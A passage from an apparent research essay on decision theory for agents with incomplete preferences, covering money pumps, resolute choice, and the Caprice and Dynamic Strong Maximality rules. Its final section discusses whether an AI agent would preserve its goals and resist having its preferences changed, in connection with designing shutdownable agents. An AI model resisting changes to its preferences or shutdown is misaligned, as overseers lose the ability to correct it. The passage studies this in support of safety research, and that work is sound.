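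If he works backwards, he sees that he would take the assistant professorship at the end. So the second offer is in effect a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. The first offer is then a choice between the associate post and the full professorship less a small fee, so he pays the fee.

A resolute candidate would turn down all three offers and keep his contract without paying anything. But he would have to refuse the assistant professorship at the last step, when he strictly prefers it to the contract he holds. Keeping to his plan therefore requires him either to act against that preference or to change it.

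An agent whose preferences are complete and free of cycles can be in the same position if it departs from expected utility theory. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so it would rather win 100 on red than on black or on yellow, even if someone adds a tiny bonus to the less certain bet. It has two options:

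- **Up:** someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent bets on red, or on black with a bonus of 2ε whatever the ball. On tails, it bets on red, or on yellow with the same bonus.
- **Down:** the agent wins 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. It also gets a bonus of ε whatever happens.

The coin cancels out the unknown proportions, so Down gives exactly a one-third chance of 100. The agent foresees that after choosing Up it would bet on red both times, which also gives a one-third chance of 100 but no bonus. It therefore chooses Down. Yet if it had chosen Up and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have received ε more than Down pays, whatever the results of the coin flip and the draw. To get the extra ε, it has to bet on black after heads even though it would strictly prefer to bet on red.

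This could not happen to an agent that follows expected utility on each of its functions, even if it had many preferential gaps. Replies to resolute choice that rely on the claim that acting against a preference is irrational therefore work against defenders of cyclic preferences or of aversion to unknown odds, but have little bearing on incomplete preferences.

### What chance adds

When all the offers are certain, an agent with gaps can avoid dominated plans just by keeping track of outcomes, without remembering a plan. In single souring, an agent that has traded the egg for the album can refuse the soured egg because it has already turned down the original egg, which it prefers. In general, the agent avoids dominated plans if it never settles for an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, and also looks ahead to what it can still get. Thornley's Caprice Rule builds on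 this idea.

In the coin example, the agent has nothing of this kind to remember, because it has not turned anything down when the coin lands heads and it can take (4, 0) or (0, 1). Whether taking (0, 1) is part of a dominated plan depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. The plan is undominated if the agent would have taken (0, 4), but if it would have taken (1, 0), the plan is Low, which is dominated.

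The agent therefore has to coordinate its choice with the one it would have made on the other branch, and even the options on that branch matter. If tails had offered only (1, 0), taking (0, 1) on heads would give an expected utility of (0.5, 0.5) and the only other plan would give (2.5, 0), so neither would dominate the other. With (0, 4) added to the tails branch, taking (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails is a dominated plan, even though an agent that sees heads can never choose (0, 4).

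An agent that settles each gap with a separate coin toss, instead of coordinating its choices, has an expected utility of 1.25 on each function, compared with 2 under High. Its choices are unbiased between the two functions, but it does worse because it often gives up 4 on the first function for 1 on the second, and often does the reverse.

The agent would not learn of its mistake through regret either. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a planner should consider how it will see matters when the plan is complete. This helps Abraham, who would look back from the foot of the mountain and wish he had stayed at home. An agent that followed Low would have no such wish, because it doesn't prefer what High would have given it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman also believes there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with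 it. This requirement fits the case better, because an agent that felt this pressure would choose High before the toss and carry it out.

### Cooperation between successive selves

Jaffray treats resolute choice as a problem of cooperation among an agent's successive selves. The first self can make only the first move of any plan, and later selves will make the rest. If they do not cooperate, each self does what it likes best given what the others will do, which is sophisticated choice. At the other extreme, the first self could dictate the entire plan. Jaffray looks for arrangements between these extremes, and thinks they are feasible because the selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

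His definition of a dominated plan is narrower than one based on expected utility. A plan is dominated if another pays at least as much whatever happens and more in some event. The least that the selves can agree to is what he calls justifiable choice, under which each self makes only choices that belong to some undominated plan. An agent that chooses this way is protected from money pumps and will never pay to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan, because choices from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

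The coin example has the same problem if we compare plans by expected utility on each function. The plan that favours the second function includes taking (0, 1) on heads, and the plan that favours the first includes taking (1, 0) on tails. Neither plan is dominated, but the two choices together make up Low.

Jaffray's stronger procedure prevents such mixtures:

1. Give every possible event a positive weight, and find the plan with the highest weighted sum of payoffs by working backwards from the end. No plan can dominate this one, since a plan that paid at least as much in every event and more in some would have a higher sum.
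2. Repeat this with different weights to get a list of undominated plans.
3. Start again from the last choice points. The self at each point picks the continuation it likes best, by its own preferences, from those that belong to plans on the list.
4. At each earlier point, the self chooses among the plans that contain the later selves' picks. It must take the whole of a plan's continuation, and may not join one self's favourite to another's if no plan on the list contains both.

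At the start of the tree, the agent is left with an undominated plan that takes some account of what its later selves want. Steps 1 and 2 also make the problem manageable, because the agent does not need to compare every possible plan.

Jaffray doubts that the selves would make unlimited sacrifices, so he considers a version in which each self accepts a continuation only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one it could enforce. This version can fail because every plan on the list may be unacceptable to some self.

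We can adapt the method to an agent with a set of utility functions by putting weights on the functions rather than on events. If the weights in the coin example add up to 1, High has the highest weighted sum whenever the first function's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8, and Low never does. The agent's selves still have to agree on a plan, but the limit on sacrifice no longer matters, because the proof above shows that no self would prefer to leave an undominated plan.

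### Must an irrational series contain an irrational choice?

Gustafsson denies that this makes incomplete preferences safe. He defends the precaution rule, under which an agent should not give up the egg for a later choice between the album and the soured egg. His argument relies on what he calls the Principle of Rational Decomposition: if an agent makes an irrational series of choices, but its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of those choices must be irrational. Otherwise, he argues, the agent could break a requirement of rationality without doing anything wrong at any moment. Such a requirement could never guide us, because we always choose at some particular moment.

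The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed single souring itself as a counterexample. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album above both the egg and the soured egg, and the other puts it below both. The agent may trade the egg for the album, because the first ranking supports that, and then the album for the soured egg, because the second does. Yet both rankings put the egg above the soured egg, so making both trades is irrational even though neither is irrational on its own.

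Gustafsson objects that an agent that made the first trade for this reason would be choosing myopically. Rabinowicz then suggested in correspondence that the agent might be wrongly confident that it would keep the album. Gustafsson answers that his main argument still applies, because the irrationality of the series gives the agent no guidance at any point in it.

A planner can naturally reply that the guidance comes when the agent chooses its plan, and again at the second trade, when it remembers the plan. Gustafsson rejects the second half of this reply because of another principle, Decision-Tree Separability, according to which whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. On this view, only the album and the soured egg matter at the second trade.

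The coin example raises a different problem for these principles. An agent that follows Low and sees heads makes a single choice, so there is no irrational series for Rational Decomposition to break up. We could extend the principle to say that a dominated plan must prescribe some irrational choice. In Low, that choice would have to be taking (0, 1) on heads or taking (1, 0) on tails. The two are mirror images, so it would be arbitrary to condemn only one. But if both are irrational regardless of what the agent would do on the other branch, we must also condemn the two plans that consistently favour one function, though neither is dominated. It seems more natural to say that the fault is in how the two choices combine. Someone who already believes that rational preferences are complete may be willing to condemn all these plans, but the argument was meant to support that belief.

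### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson's direct objection to resolute choice is that it sounds plausible only until its defenders explain how it works. He finds six such explanations in the literature.

| Approach | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against what you prefer, all things considered |
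| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan | If the agent must change its preferences to be safe, the old ones seem irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to deviate | People who adopt a plan are normally still able to deviate |
| Second-Order | It keeps its preferences but also has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | That preference should already count among its overall preferences |
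| Fine-Grained | It cares whether it reached an outcome by sticking to the plan | It is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it does not prefer the plan, deviating does not seem irrational |

He also objects that an agent able to revise its preferences or constrain its later choices has an option that the original decision problem did not include. Odysseus, for example, could have himself tied to the mast because he had a rope and a crew, which not every traveller has. If we added the option but made it so unattractive that the agent would not take it, the agent would face the original pump again.

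The economist Mark Machina has defended something like the Fine-Grained Approach with the case of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but prefers to decide by tossing a coin. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, so it seems that what might have happened still matters to her. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. This seems right, but it does not apply to Low, where the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about.

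An agent that meets the assumptions of the proof needs only the Conservative Approach to protect itself, which Gustafsson traces to Rabinowicz. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent would plan to decline every offer and keep A, and this would stop the pump. It trusts itself to choose A over B− at the last choice point, so it need not pay for safety at the first.

Gustafsson asks why the agent should keep to the plan when it comes to choose between A and B−. It has a gap between them, and it never preferred the plan that ends in A to the one that ends in B−. It presumably ruled out the plan ending in B− only because it could have had B instead, and that reason no longer applies once B is unavailable. Taking B− would make turning down B look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks this is no reason to choose differently now.

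This objection is much weaker than Gustafsson's objection to acting against a preference, because it shows at most that the agent would be permitted to deviate from its plan. He accepts that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if we treat the approach as a requirement of rationality. An agent may therefore keep its plans as a policy without making any choice he would call irrational. But his precaution rule would still forbid the agent to give up the egg in the first place.

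In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou introduces the general worry that commitment is either redundant, because the agent would choose the option anyway, or irrational, because the agent would be better off choosing something else. When the agent has a preferential gap between the options, a commitment can avoid both problems. It makes a difference because the agent's preferences do not already lead it to the planned option, and the agent does not prefer anything else. Philosophers still disagree about whether a past decision can give the agent a reason to choose one way when its preferences give it none. Bratman thinks it can, but Gustafsson thinks the agent would be attending to something that no longer matters.

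Thornley responds that, for AI, the question is what agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. An artificial agent that reliably keeps its plans will avoid dominated plans whether or not philosophers can say why it should. An agent that keeps its plans across preferential gaps is also more plausible than one that drinks the toxin, because it never has to resist a preference for another option. But its preferences don't make it keep the plan either, so the habit has to come from something else, such as its training.

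## Which planning rules avoid dominated plans without completing preferences?

Keeping to a plan protects an agent only if the plan is good, so the agent also needs a rule for which plans it may adopt. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed a rule that excludes dominated plans and otherwise leaves the agent free to choose across its preferential gaps. Both rules stop the basic money pumps. When outcomes depend on chance, it also matters whether the agent keeps the plan it adopted or picks a new one at each step.

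### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. It has two parts:

1. Do not make a series of trades if another available series has a result that ranks at least as high on each of your utility functions and higher on at least one.
2. Choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the series that remain.

Applied to the egg and the album, the rule gives these verdicts:

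| Series of trades | Single souring | Single sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | A: allowed | A: forbidden, since A+ is better on both functions |
| Trade once | B: allowed | B: allowed |
| Trade twice | A−: forbidden, since A is better on both functions | A+: allowed |

In single souring, the rule has the same effect as a policy from *There are no coherence theorems* of never settling for anything you disprefer to an option you have turned down. In single sweetening, the agent has to look ahead and give up the egg, even though it does not prefer the album, because keeping the egg would mean settling for less than A+. Once it has the album, it may keep it or go on to A+.

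Thornley took the name Caprice from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's rule for agents that are unsure about probabilities. Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* represents such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, so a gamble no longer has a single expected value. As philosophers usually state the rule, the agent may choose any option that does best on at least one function in the set. *Decision making under indeterminacy* also uses a rule called Caprice, for agents whose state of mind could settle into any of several precise states.

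Thornley's rule is more permissive than one that allows only plans that are best on some function in the agent's set. In the coin example, High has an expected utility of 2 on each function. Each of the two plans that favour one function scores 2.5 on that function, so High is best on neither. The stricter rule would therefore exclude High, unless the set also included functions that weigh the two more evenly. Thornley's rule allows High either way, because no other plan does at least as well on both functions.

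### Strong maximality and Petersen's rule

Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong maximality is stricter than maximality, the standard rule for incomplete preferences, which lets an agent choose any option as long as it does not prefer another available option. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, is indifferent between y and z, and has no preference between x and z. Maximality allows both x and z. Under strong maximality, the agent first removes y because it prefers x. It then removes z because it likes z no better than y, which it has already removed. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove.

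The two rules differ only for agents whose preferences are not transitive. If an agent has a set of utility functions, and x beats y while y and z are equal on every function, then x also beats z, so maximality already excludes z. Bradley wants a rule for intransitive agents too, because he thinks that if preferences need not be complete, they need not be transitive either. Transitivity can force an agent to fill a gap in its preferences. If it likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it has to like x at least as much as z, even if it cannot compare x and z.

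Bradley requires only that preferences be Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. This is the condition under which a transitive completion exists. He proves that strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences meet this condition.

Petersen calls his own rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. Let M(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those still available at choice point n, and let M(0) be the same set at the start. The agent may follow plan p at n if and only if:

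1. p is in M(n), and
2. no plan q in M(n) was in M(0) when p was not.

In single souring, an agent that has traded the egg for the album can keep the album or take the soured egg. Both options meet the first condition because the agent has a gap between them. At the start, the agent could still have had the original egg, so M(0) contained the plan to end with the album but not the plan to end with the soured egg. The second condition therefore excludes the soured egg.

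Petersen informally states the second condition as requiring that no other such plan was "previously more choiceworthy". "More choiceworthy" can't just mean "preferred". The agent never preferred the album to the soured egg, so on that reading it could still take the soured egg, which contradicts what Petersen proves about the rule.

The second condition only narrows down the options that meet the first, so the agent never has to act against a preference. The rule also stops Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. Only the plans that end with A or B are in M(0), so the agent declines the first offer.

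### What Petersen proves

Petersen considers several ways of choosing, including naive choice, because theorists disagree about which one is rational. A naive agent picks its favourite plan as if it were sure to carry it out, but it picks again at every later choice point.

| Way of choosing | When all offers are certain | When outcomes depend on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with strong maximality | No forcing pump works, but the agent may still take a loss that its preferences permit | No result |
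| Naive, with Petersen's rule | The agent ends with an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable earlier, if the chances do not depend on the plan |
| Sophisticated, with Petersen's rule | The agent ends with an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start | The same match between earlier and later, even if the chances depend on the plan |
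| Resolute | The agent carries out the acceptable plan it chose | The agent carries out the acceptable plan it chose |

Both results about chance assume that a plan's value on each function is the probability-weighted average of its continuations' values, and that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree. The result for the naive agent also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

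The toxin puzzle breaks this last assumption. In it, a naive agent would plan tonight to drink the toxin, then change its plan tomorrow. Petersen points out that naive agents with complete preferences face the same restriction, so it does not count against preferential gaps in particular.

A sophisticated agent cannot work backwards through a preferential gap in the usual way, so Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into one version for each choice the agent might make there. The agent solves each version and then picks its favourite solution.

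In single souring, one version assumes that the agent would keep the album, so the solution is either the egg or the album. The other version assumes that the agent would trade the album for the soured egg, so the solution is to keep the original egg. The agent doesn't plan to make both trades in either version.

With ordinary strong maximality, though, splitting does not always prevent a loss. Suppose an agent prefers z to y and y to x but has no preference between z and x. It can take x now or choose between y and z later. Working backwards, it sees that it would later choose z, so its first choice is in effect between x and z. It has no preference between these, so it may take x, even though it prefers y and could have had it.

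Petersen attributes this kind of failure to working backwards, which compares only a few options at a time. Two options can both be acceptable when compared only with each other, even if only one of them would be acceptable in a larger set. Strong maximality excludes x if the agent compares x, y and z together. Petersen's rule also excludes x, because it checks every option against the full set of plans at the start.

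The result for sophisticated agents covers cases like the toxin puzzle, but Petersen claims only that the agent can carry out the best of its feasible plans. A sophisticated agent considers only plans that it would carry out, and it would not drink the toxin once the money was settled, so the result does not imply that it gets the million dollars. Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents because they keep to an acceptable plan by definition.

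### Choosing again after the toss

In the coin example, Petersen's rule excludes Low before the toss, so M(0) contains High and the two plans that favour one function. If the coin then lands heads, the agent can take (4, 0) or (0, 1). Both meet the first condition because the agent has a gap between them. The effect of the second condition depends on whether we compare continuations or whole plans.

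If we compare continuations, both options on heads are acceptable, because High includes (4, 0) and the plan that favours the second function includes (0, 1). Both options on tails are acceptable for the same reason. So the agent may take (0, 1) on heads when it would have taken (1, 0) on tails, and these two choices make up Low.

If we compare whole plans, taking (0, 1) on heads is acceptable as part of the plan that favours the second function but not as part of Low. Petersen's result for chance events requires comparing whole plans, because it holds that a plan is acceptable after the toss exactly when it was acceptable before. The two plans prescribe the same choice on heads, but only one was acceptable before the toss. An agent that looked only at the continuation could not treat them differently afterwards.

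The whole-plan reading explains why the result holds for an agent with a set of utility functions. Any continuation of an undominated plan is also undominated, so the plan meets both conditions on every branch it might reach. A dominated plan always fails the second condition, because some undominated plan is available for comparison on the same branch.

Even so, a naive agent can act as Low prescribes, as it could under Jaffray's justifiable choice. If the coin lands heads, it may adopt the plan that favours the second function, and if it lands tails, the plan that favours the first. Petersen's result ensures that the agent adopts only undominated plans. The agent must also keep the plan it adopted, or settle its preference gaps by a method that gives matching answers on every branch, to be sure that its choices on different branches fit together.

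Checking one branch at a time would not reveal the problem. Decision theorists call a solution subtree perfect if, at each later point, it matches what the agent would accept when facing that point alone. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) studies this property and credits Rabinowicz with suggesting its link to separability, the idea that only what the agent can still reach should matter. Maximality fails this test in single souring, because an agent facing the second trade alone may take the soured egg, which is not part of any acceptable plan. In the coin example, the acceptable choices on both heads and tails match those in the acceptable plans, but the agent may still follow Low.

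The same question about what to compare applies to the Caprice Rule. One commenter read the rule as telling the agent to pick an undominated policy and carry it out without further thought, in which case the agent avoids Low. But Thornley's own method for chance events uses predictions of later choices to evaluate earlier ones. That doesn't help in the coin example, because the agent has no choice to make before the toss. After the toss it faces a preferential gap, and it needs to remember a plan for both results.

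The second part of the Caprice Rule needs a further restriction. Suppose the agent draws one of the three undominated plans at random before the toss, with equal chances, and keeps to it. Its expected utility is the average of (2, 2), (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5), which is (1.5, 1.5). High is better on both functions, so the agent prefers High to the draw, even though every plan it could draw is undominated. The expected utility is the same if the agent draws after the toss. To avoid choosing a draw that it likes less than High, the agent would also have to apply the first part of the rule to random ways of choosing a plan. This would rule out drawing evenly from all three plans but still allow the agent to choose High.

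### Offers the agent does not know about

Wentworth illustrated his objection about unknown trades with an example in which he and Lorell own a mushroom pizza, and someone offers them an anchovy pizza for it. However carefully they think ahead, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth thought that rules like Thornley's exploit ways in which decision trees, especially small ones, model the world poorly.

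Wentworth also noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is only indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. He suspected that small decision trees produce this result by leaving out most trades, which amounts to assuming that those trades have zero probability. He expected such cases to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade.

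Thornley replied with the tree in which A+ has a 50% chance of becoming available, which treats the unknown offer as a chance event. Wentworth had already granted that this could work in principle. Petersen's results, like Thornley's method, do not depend on the size of the tree. They hold whenever some tree faithfully represents the agent's situation and the agent applies the rule to it.

This answers the complaint that the rules work only when the agent knows which offers it will get. But unknown offers also make the coordination problem more common, because whether an offer arrives is a chance event. The agent therefore needs a policy that covers every offer it thinks possible.

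The number of such policies grows quickly. If one of 20 offers will arrive and the agent could accept or refuse each, it has over a million policies to compare. A method that takes less computation is to fix a weight for each utility function and always choose the option with the highest weighted sum. In the coin example, equal weights lead the agent to follow High without remembering a plan. However, an agent that always used the same weights would choose much as if it had a single utility function, which raises the worry about trammelling.

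An agent with preference gaps can still avoid dominated plans in larger decision trees, but this becomes harder without a simple way to settle the gaps. Wentworth's observation about indifference also still holds. An agent that already has an undominated plan has nothing to gain, by its own lights, from completing its preferences, but this doesn't give it a reason to keep its gaps.

The replies also cover offers that the agent has not thought of. Suppose it believes that trading the egg will bring it only the album, when in fact an offer of A+ would follow. It may keep the egg and miss the extra dollar. Thornley argues that an agent that is aware of an offer can take it into account and avoid any lottery it disprefers, while missing an offer it is unaware of cannot prompt it to change its preferences.

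Petersen adds that complete preferences would not solve this problem. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album might also keep the egg, and would regret it on learning about A+. An agent that preferred the egg to the album would certainly keep it. The mistake comes from what these agents believe about their options, and completing their preferences would not correct those beliefs.

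An agent may also receive an offer it did not foresee. Petersen extends his rule to this case by having the agent compare its options with everything it knew it could have had before. An agent that gave up the egg for the album would refuse a surprise offer of the soured egg, because it knowingly passed up the original egg.

The argument here requires transitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers x to z and z to y but has no preference between x and y. It turns down x for y, and then someone unexpectedly offers it z in exchange for y. The agent prefers z to y, but it has already turned down x, which it prefers to z. If its preferences were transitive, it would have preferred x to y and would not have taken y.

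Thornley and Petersen are right that missing an unforeseen offer does not show that the agent's preferences were flawed. But an agent that is often surprised should come to expect further offers, even if it cannot say what they will be. Once it gives them some probability, it can no longer plead ignorance and has to plan for them. The dilemma also concerns only what the agent knows. A designer who can foresee the offers may have a reason to change the agent's preferences in advance, even if the agent would never see the need.

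## When would an agent pay to bind itself in advance?

An agent that knows it is bad at keeping plans, and expects to pick arbitrarily whenever it faces a preferential gap, might do better to settle those choices beforehand. Unlike resolve, precommitment adds a choice point before the problem begins, where the agent can bind itself, perhaps for a fee, or leave its later choices open. Gustafsson objects that the added choice changes the original problem. That objection is fair if precommitment is meant to defend incomplete preferences, but we can still ask what an agent that has the option would give up to use it.

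### The price in the coin example

In the coin example, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 1) on heads, and between (1, 0) and (0, 4) on tails. It could fix in advance a single act, a whole plan, or the preferences it will later use to choose. Suppose it picks at random whenever it has left a choice open.

| What the agent fixes beforehand | Expected utility | Does it prefer this to fixing nothing? |
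|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.25, 1.25) | |
| One act: take (4, 0) on heads | (2.25, 1) | No, it has a gap |
| A plan: High | (2, 2) | Yes |
| A preference for the higher sum of the two payoffs | (2, 2) | Yes |
| A preference for whatever the first function favours | (2.5, 0) | No, it has a gap |

Fixing one act raises the value of the first function and lowers the value of the second. Fixing the other act too moves the agent from (2.25, 1) to (2, 2), which is slightly worse on the first function and much better on the second. An agent that can buy the two commitments only one at a time therefore has a preferential gap at each purchase, and it may refuse both even though it prefers having both to having neither. The coordination problem now arises earlier, when the agent chooses its commitments, so the agent needs a plan for those choices.

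Changing the agent's preferences can work, depending on how they change. Any transitive completion rules out Low. Low takes (0, 1) over (4, 0) and (1, 0) over (0, 4), but the agent already prefers (4, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 4) to (0, 1), so a ranking that led to Low would contain a cycle. But a completion may also lead the agent to favour one function throughout, which the agent does not prefer to picking at random. The agent has a reason to buy a completion that leads to High, but binding itself to High gives it the same lottery without adding any rankings. A completion would also settle choices unrelated to the coin.

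The agent prefers to bind itself to High if the fee leaves it with at least 1.25 on each function and more on one of them. It would therefore give up almost 0.75 on both. A fee of 1 on the first function and nothing on the second would leave it with (1, 2). The agent has a preferential gap between that and (1.25, 1.25), so it might or might not pay.

An agent that was sure to follow Low would pay up to 1.5 on each function. One that already follows High would pay nothing, because it would make the same choices anyway and lose the fee. An agent that keeps its plans only some of the time falls in between. If it follows High with probability r at each choice point and otherwise picks at random, it expects 1.25 + 0.75r on each function, so binding itself is worth 0.75(1 − r), or 0.075 when r is 0.9. All these agents can have the same preferential gaps, and the amount each would pay depends on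 how badly it expects to coordinate its choices.

### Selling the agent a completion

The commenter who had argued against Thornley that keeping the egg is a mistake tried to build a money pump from this. He imagined ending up with the egg in single sweetening and regretting the missed extra dollar. He thought an agent should pay a small fee at the start to fill its preferential gap between the egg and the album and so avoid the regret.

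Let q be the probability that the agent trades the egg (A) for the album (B), and p the probability that it then trades the album for A+. If it pays no fee, it ends up with A with probability 1 − q, B with probability q(1 − p), and A+ with probability qp. In the commenter's first version, paying the fee ensured that the agent made the first trade and left p unchanged. He claimed that the result statewise dominated the original lottery, then noticed that it only pseudodominated the original, because the agent would sometimes end up with the album when it would otherwise have kept the egg.

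He fixed this by also changing the second step, so that the overall chance of the album stayed at q(1 − p). After another correction to his probabilities, his lottery replaced the whole chance of the plain egg with a chance of the egg plus a dollar. With q and p both one half, and the illustrative utilities for the egg and the album, the three lotteries are as follows.

| | A | B | A+ | Collector's function | Family function |
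|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| First version | 0% | 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Repaired version | 0% | 25% | 75% | 8.75 | 4.75 |

The agent has a gap between the first two lotteries but prefers the third to the first. It would pay up to 50 cents for the third, or 1 − q dollars in general. It could get this benefit without completing its preferences, by binding itself to trade for the album and then letting a random device decide whether to go on to A+, with a 75% chance of going on. It would still have a gap between the egg and the album.

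The pump works only if the agent sometimes keeps the egg (q is less than 1). The commenter had misread Thornley as saying that the Caprice Rule allows this. While reading Gustafsson, he realised that he had oversimplified the decision tree, and he withdrew the pump for agents that follow the rule. When A+ is certain to be on offer, the rule forbids keeping the egg, so q is 1 and the repaired lottery is identical to the original one. He concluded that it would be pointless for such an agent to change its own preferences.

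This is right for single sweetening, but a version of the pump returns in Thornley's tree, where the agent has only a 50% chance of being offered A+. The agent can keep the egg, worth (10, 2). It can trade, refuse any further offer and keep the album, worth (2, 10). Or it can trade and take A+ if offered, which is worth (6.5, 6.5) in expectation. None of these plans dominates another, so the Caprice Rule allows all three.

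Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin between the first two plans. It ends with the egg half the time and the album the other half. Under the third plan, it would have A+ half the time and the album the other half. The third plan is better by 0.5 on both functions, so an agent that expected to toss the coin would pay up to 50 cents to bind itself to that plan. To avoid the fee, it has to apply the first part of the Caprice Rule to random ways of choosing a plan, as in the coin example. It will then refuse to toss the coin and again have no use for a commitment.

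### A far-sighted designer and a myopic agent

Something other than the agent can also do the binding. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an agent might trade myopically after a designer, evolution or a training process has shaped its preferences to account for the future. This avoids Thornley's reply that offers an agent never knew about put no pressure on it to change.

Thornley asks how much such a designer could achieve. Suppose the agent will face one of two money pumps, each beginning with a choice between A and B. The agent has a preferential gap between the two and will pick A with probability x.

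| Pump | If the agent picks A | If the agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A+ pump | It ends with A and misses A+ | It can go on to A+ |
| B+ pump | It can go on to B+ | It ends with B and misses B+ |

Let x be the probability that the agent picks A. If the pumps are equally likely, the chance of a dominated result is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is 0.5 whatever x is, so making the agent always prefer A, or always prefer B, doesn't lower the risk. If the A+ pump has a probability of 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, the chance is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x, and the designer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always pick B. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and a far-sighted agent can avoid both pumps with the Caprice Rule while keeping its preferential gap.

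Even the reduction to 0.4 may not be an improvement by the agent's own preferences. Thornley points out that a commitment of this kind also moves probability between the egg and the album. The effect depends on what the agent does at its second choice. Let B+ be worth (3, 11), and compare an agent that always picks B with one that picks A or B at random:

- If the agent always takes the sweetened option when it can, the commitment raises its expected utility from (7.3, 5.7) to (7.4, 5.8), so the designer has done it a small favour.
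- If it picks at random at the second choice too, the commitment takes it from (6.65, 5.85) to (4.7, 7.9). It has a gap between these, although its chance of a dominated result is lower.

Thornley adds a case in which a myopic agent has complete preferences, preferring A+ to A and A to A−. If the agent trades A for A−, it has a 0.6 probability of being able to go on to A+ and a 0.4 probability of being stuck with A−. Without a commitment, it refuses to trade down. Suppose A+ is worth a dollar more than A, and A is worth a dollar more than A−. If a designer binds the agent to trade down, it gains 20 cents on average (0.6 − 0.4). But if A− is worth over $1.50 less than A, the same commitment makes the agent worse off on average, even though it still lowers the chance of a dominated result from 0.6 to 0.4.

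This agent has complete preferences, yet it can still benefit from a commitment because it cannot foresee where a trade leads. Thornley therefore thinks that the designer's argument is mostly about the value of commitment for agents that lack foresight, and only incidentally about incomplete preferences. Another commenter found the setup odd, because a process that shapes an agent strongly enough to remove dominated plans would presumably also give it foresight, which avoids more of the same losses.

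Thornley concedes that a designer could complete a myopic agent's preferences, and that ordinary training may make this hard to avoid. That is a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to build an agent whose preferences stay incomplete. But the people who train the agent are the far-sighted designers, and they may have reasons to leave its preferences incomplete.

### Would the agent resist having its gaps filled?

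Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent which keeps to good plans has no reason to complete its preferences in advance. But if someone offered to complete them for free, the agent might agree.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley worries that an agent with preference gaps may not keep them. AI researchers often argue that a capable agent will protect its goals, because a later self with different goals would serve the present ones badly. An agent that prefers the egg to the soured egg will resist a change that reverses this preference, since it would then choose the soured egg. But suppose the agent has a gap between the album and the egg, and a change makes it prefer the album. It will then choose the album, and it has no preference against that now. So the usual argument gives the agent a reason to keep its strict preferences but not its gaps. Thornley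 thinks the risk of losing the gaps is greater because filling them is one way to avoid dominated plans, even if it is not the only way.

Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the usual argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it does not fail to pursue any goal it still has. If they are right, gaps are in principle no more fragile than strict preferences, and whether either lasts depends on how the agent was built. Thornley has considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but would not want to rely on it.

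His more developed reply is that filling a gap uses up resources. He wants agents to follow a rule called Timestep Dominance, which forbids choosing an option if another gives at least as much expected utility for every possible shutdown time and more for some. Filling its gaps between different shutdown times would use some of the agent's resources without improving what it achieves for any given shutdown time, so the agent would decline. *The shutdown problem* offers this argument only as an idea worth exploring. By itself, the argument does not cover a change that uses none of the agent's resources, such as one that its developers make by accident.

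Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University, has an argument that could also apply to free changes. As Thornley reports it, an agent with preferential gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling them would lead it to choose between other options in ways that look bad by its current preferences. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of the argument and had not yet read the longer one.

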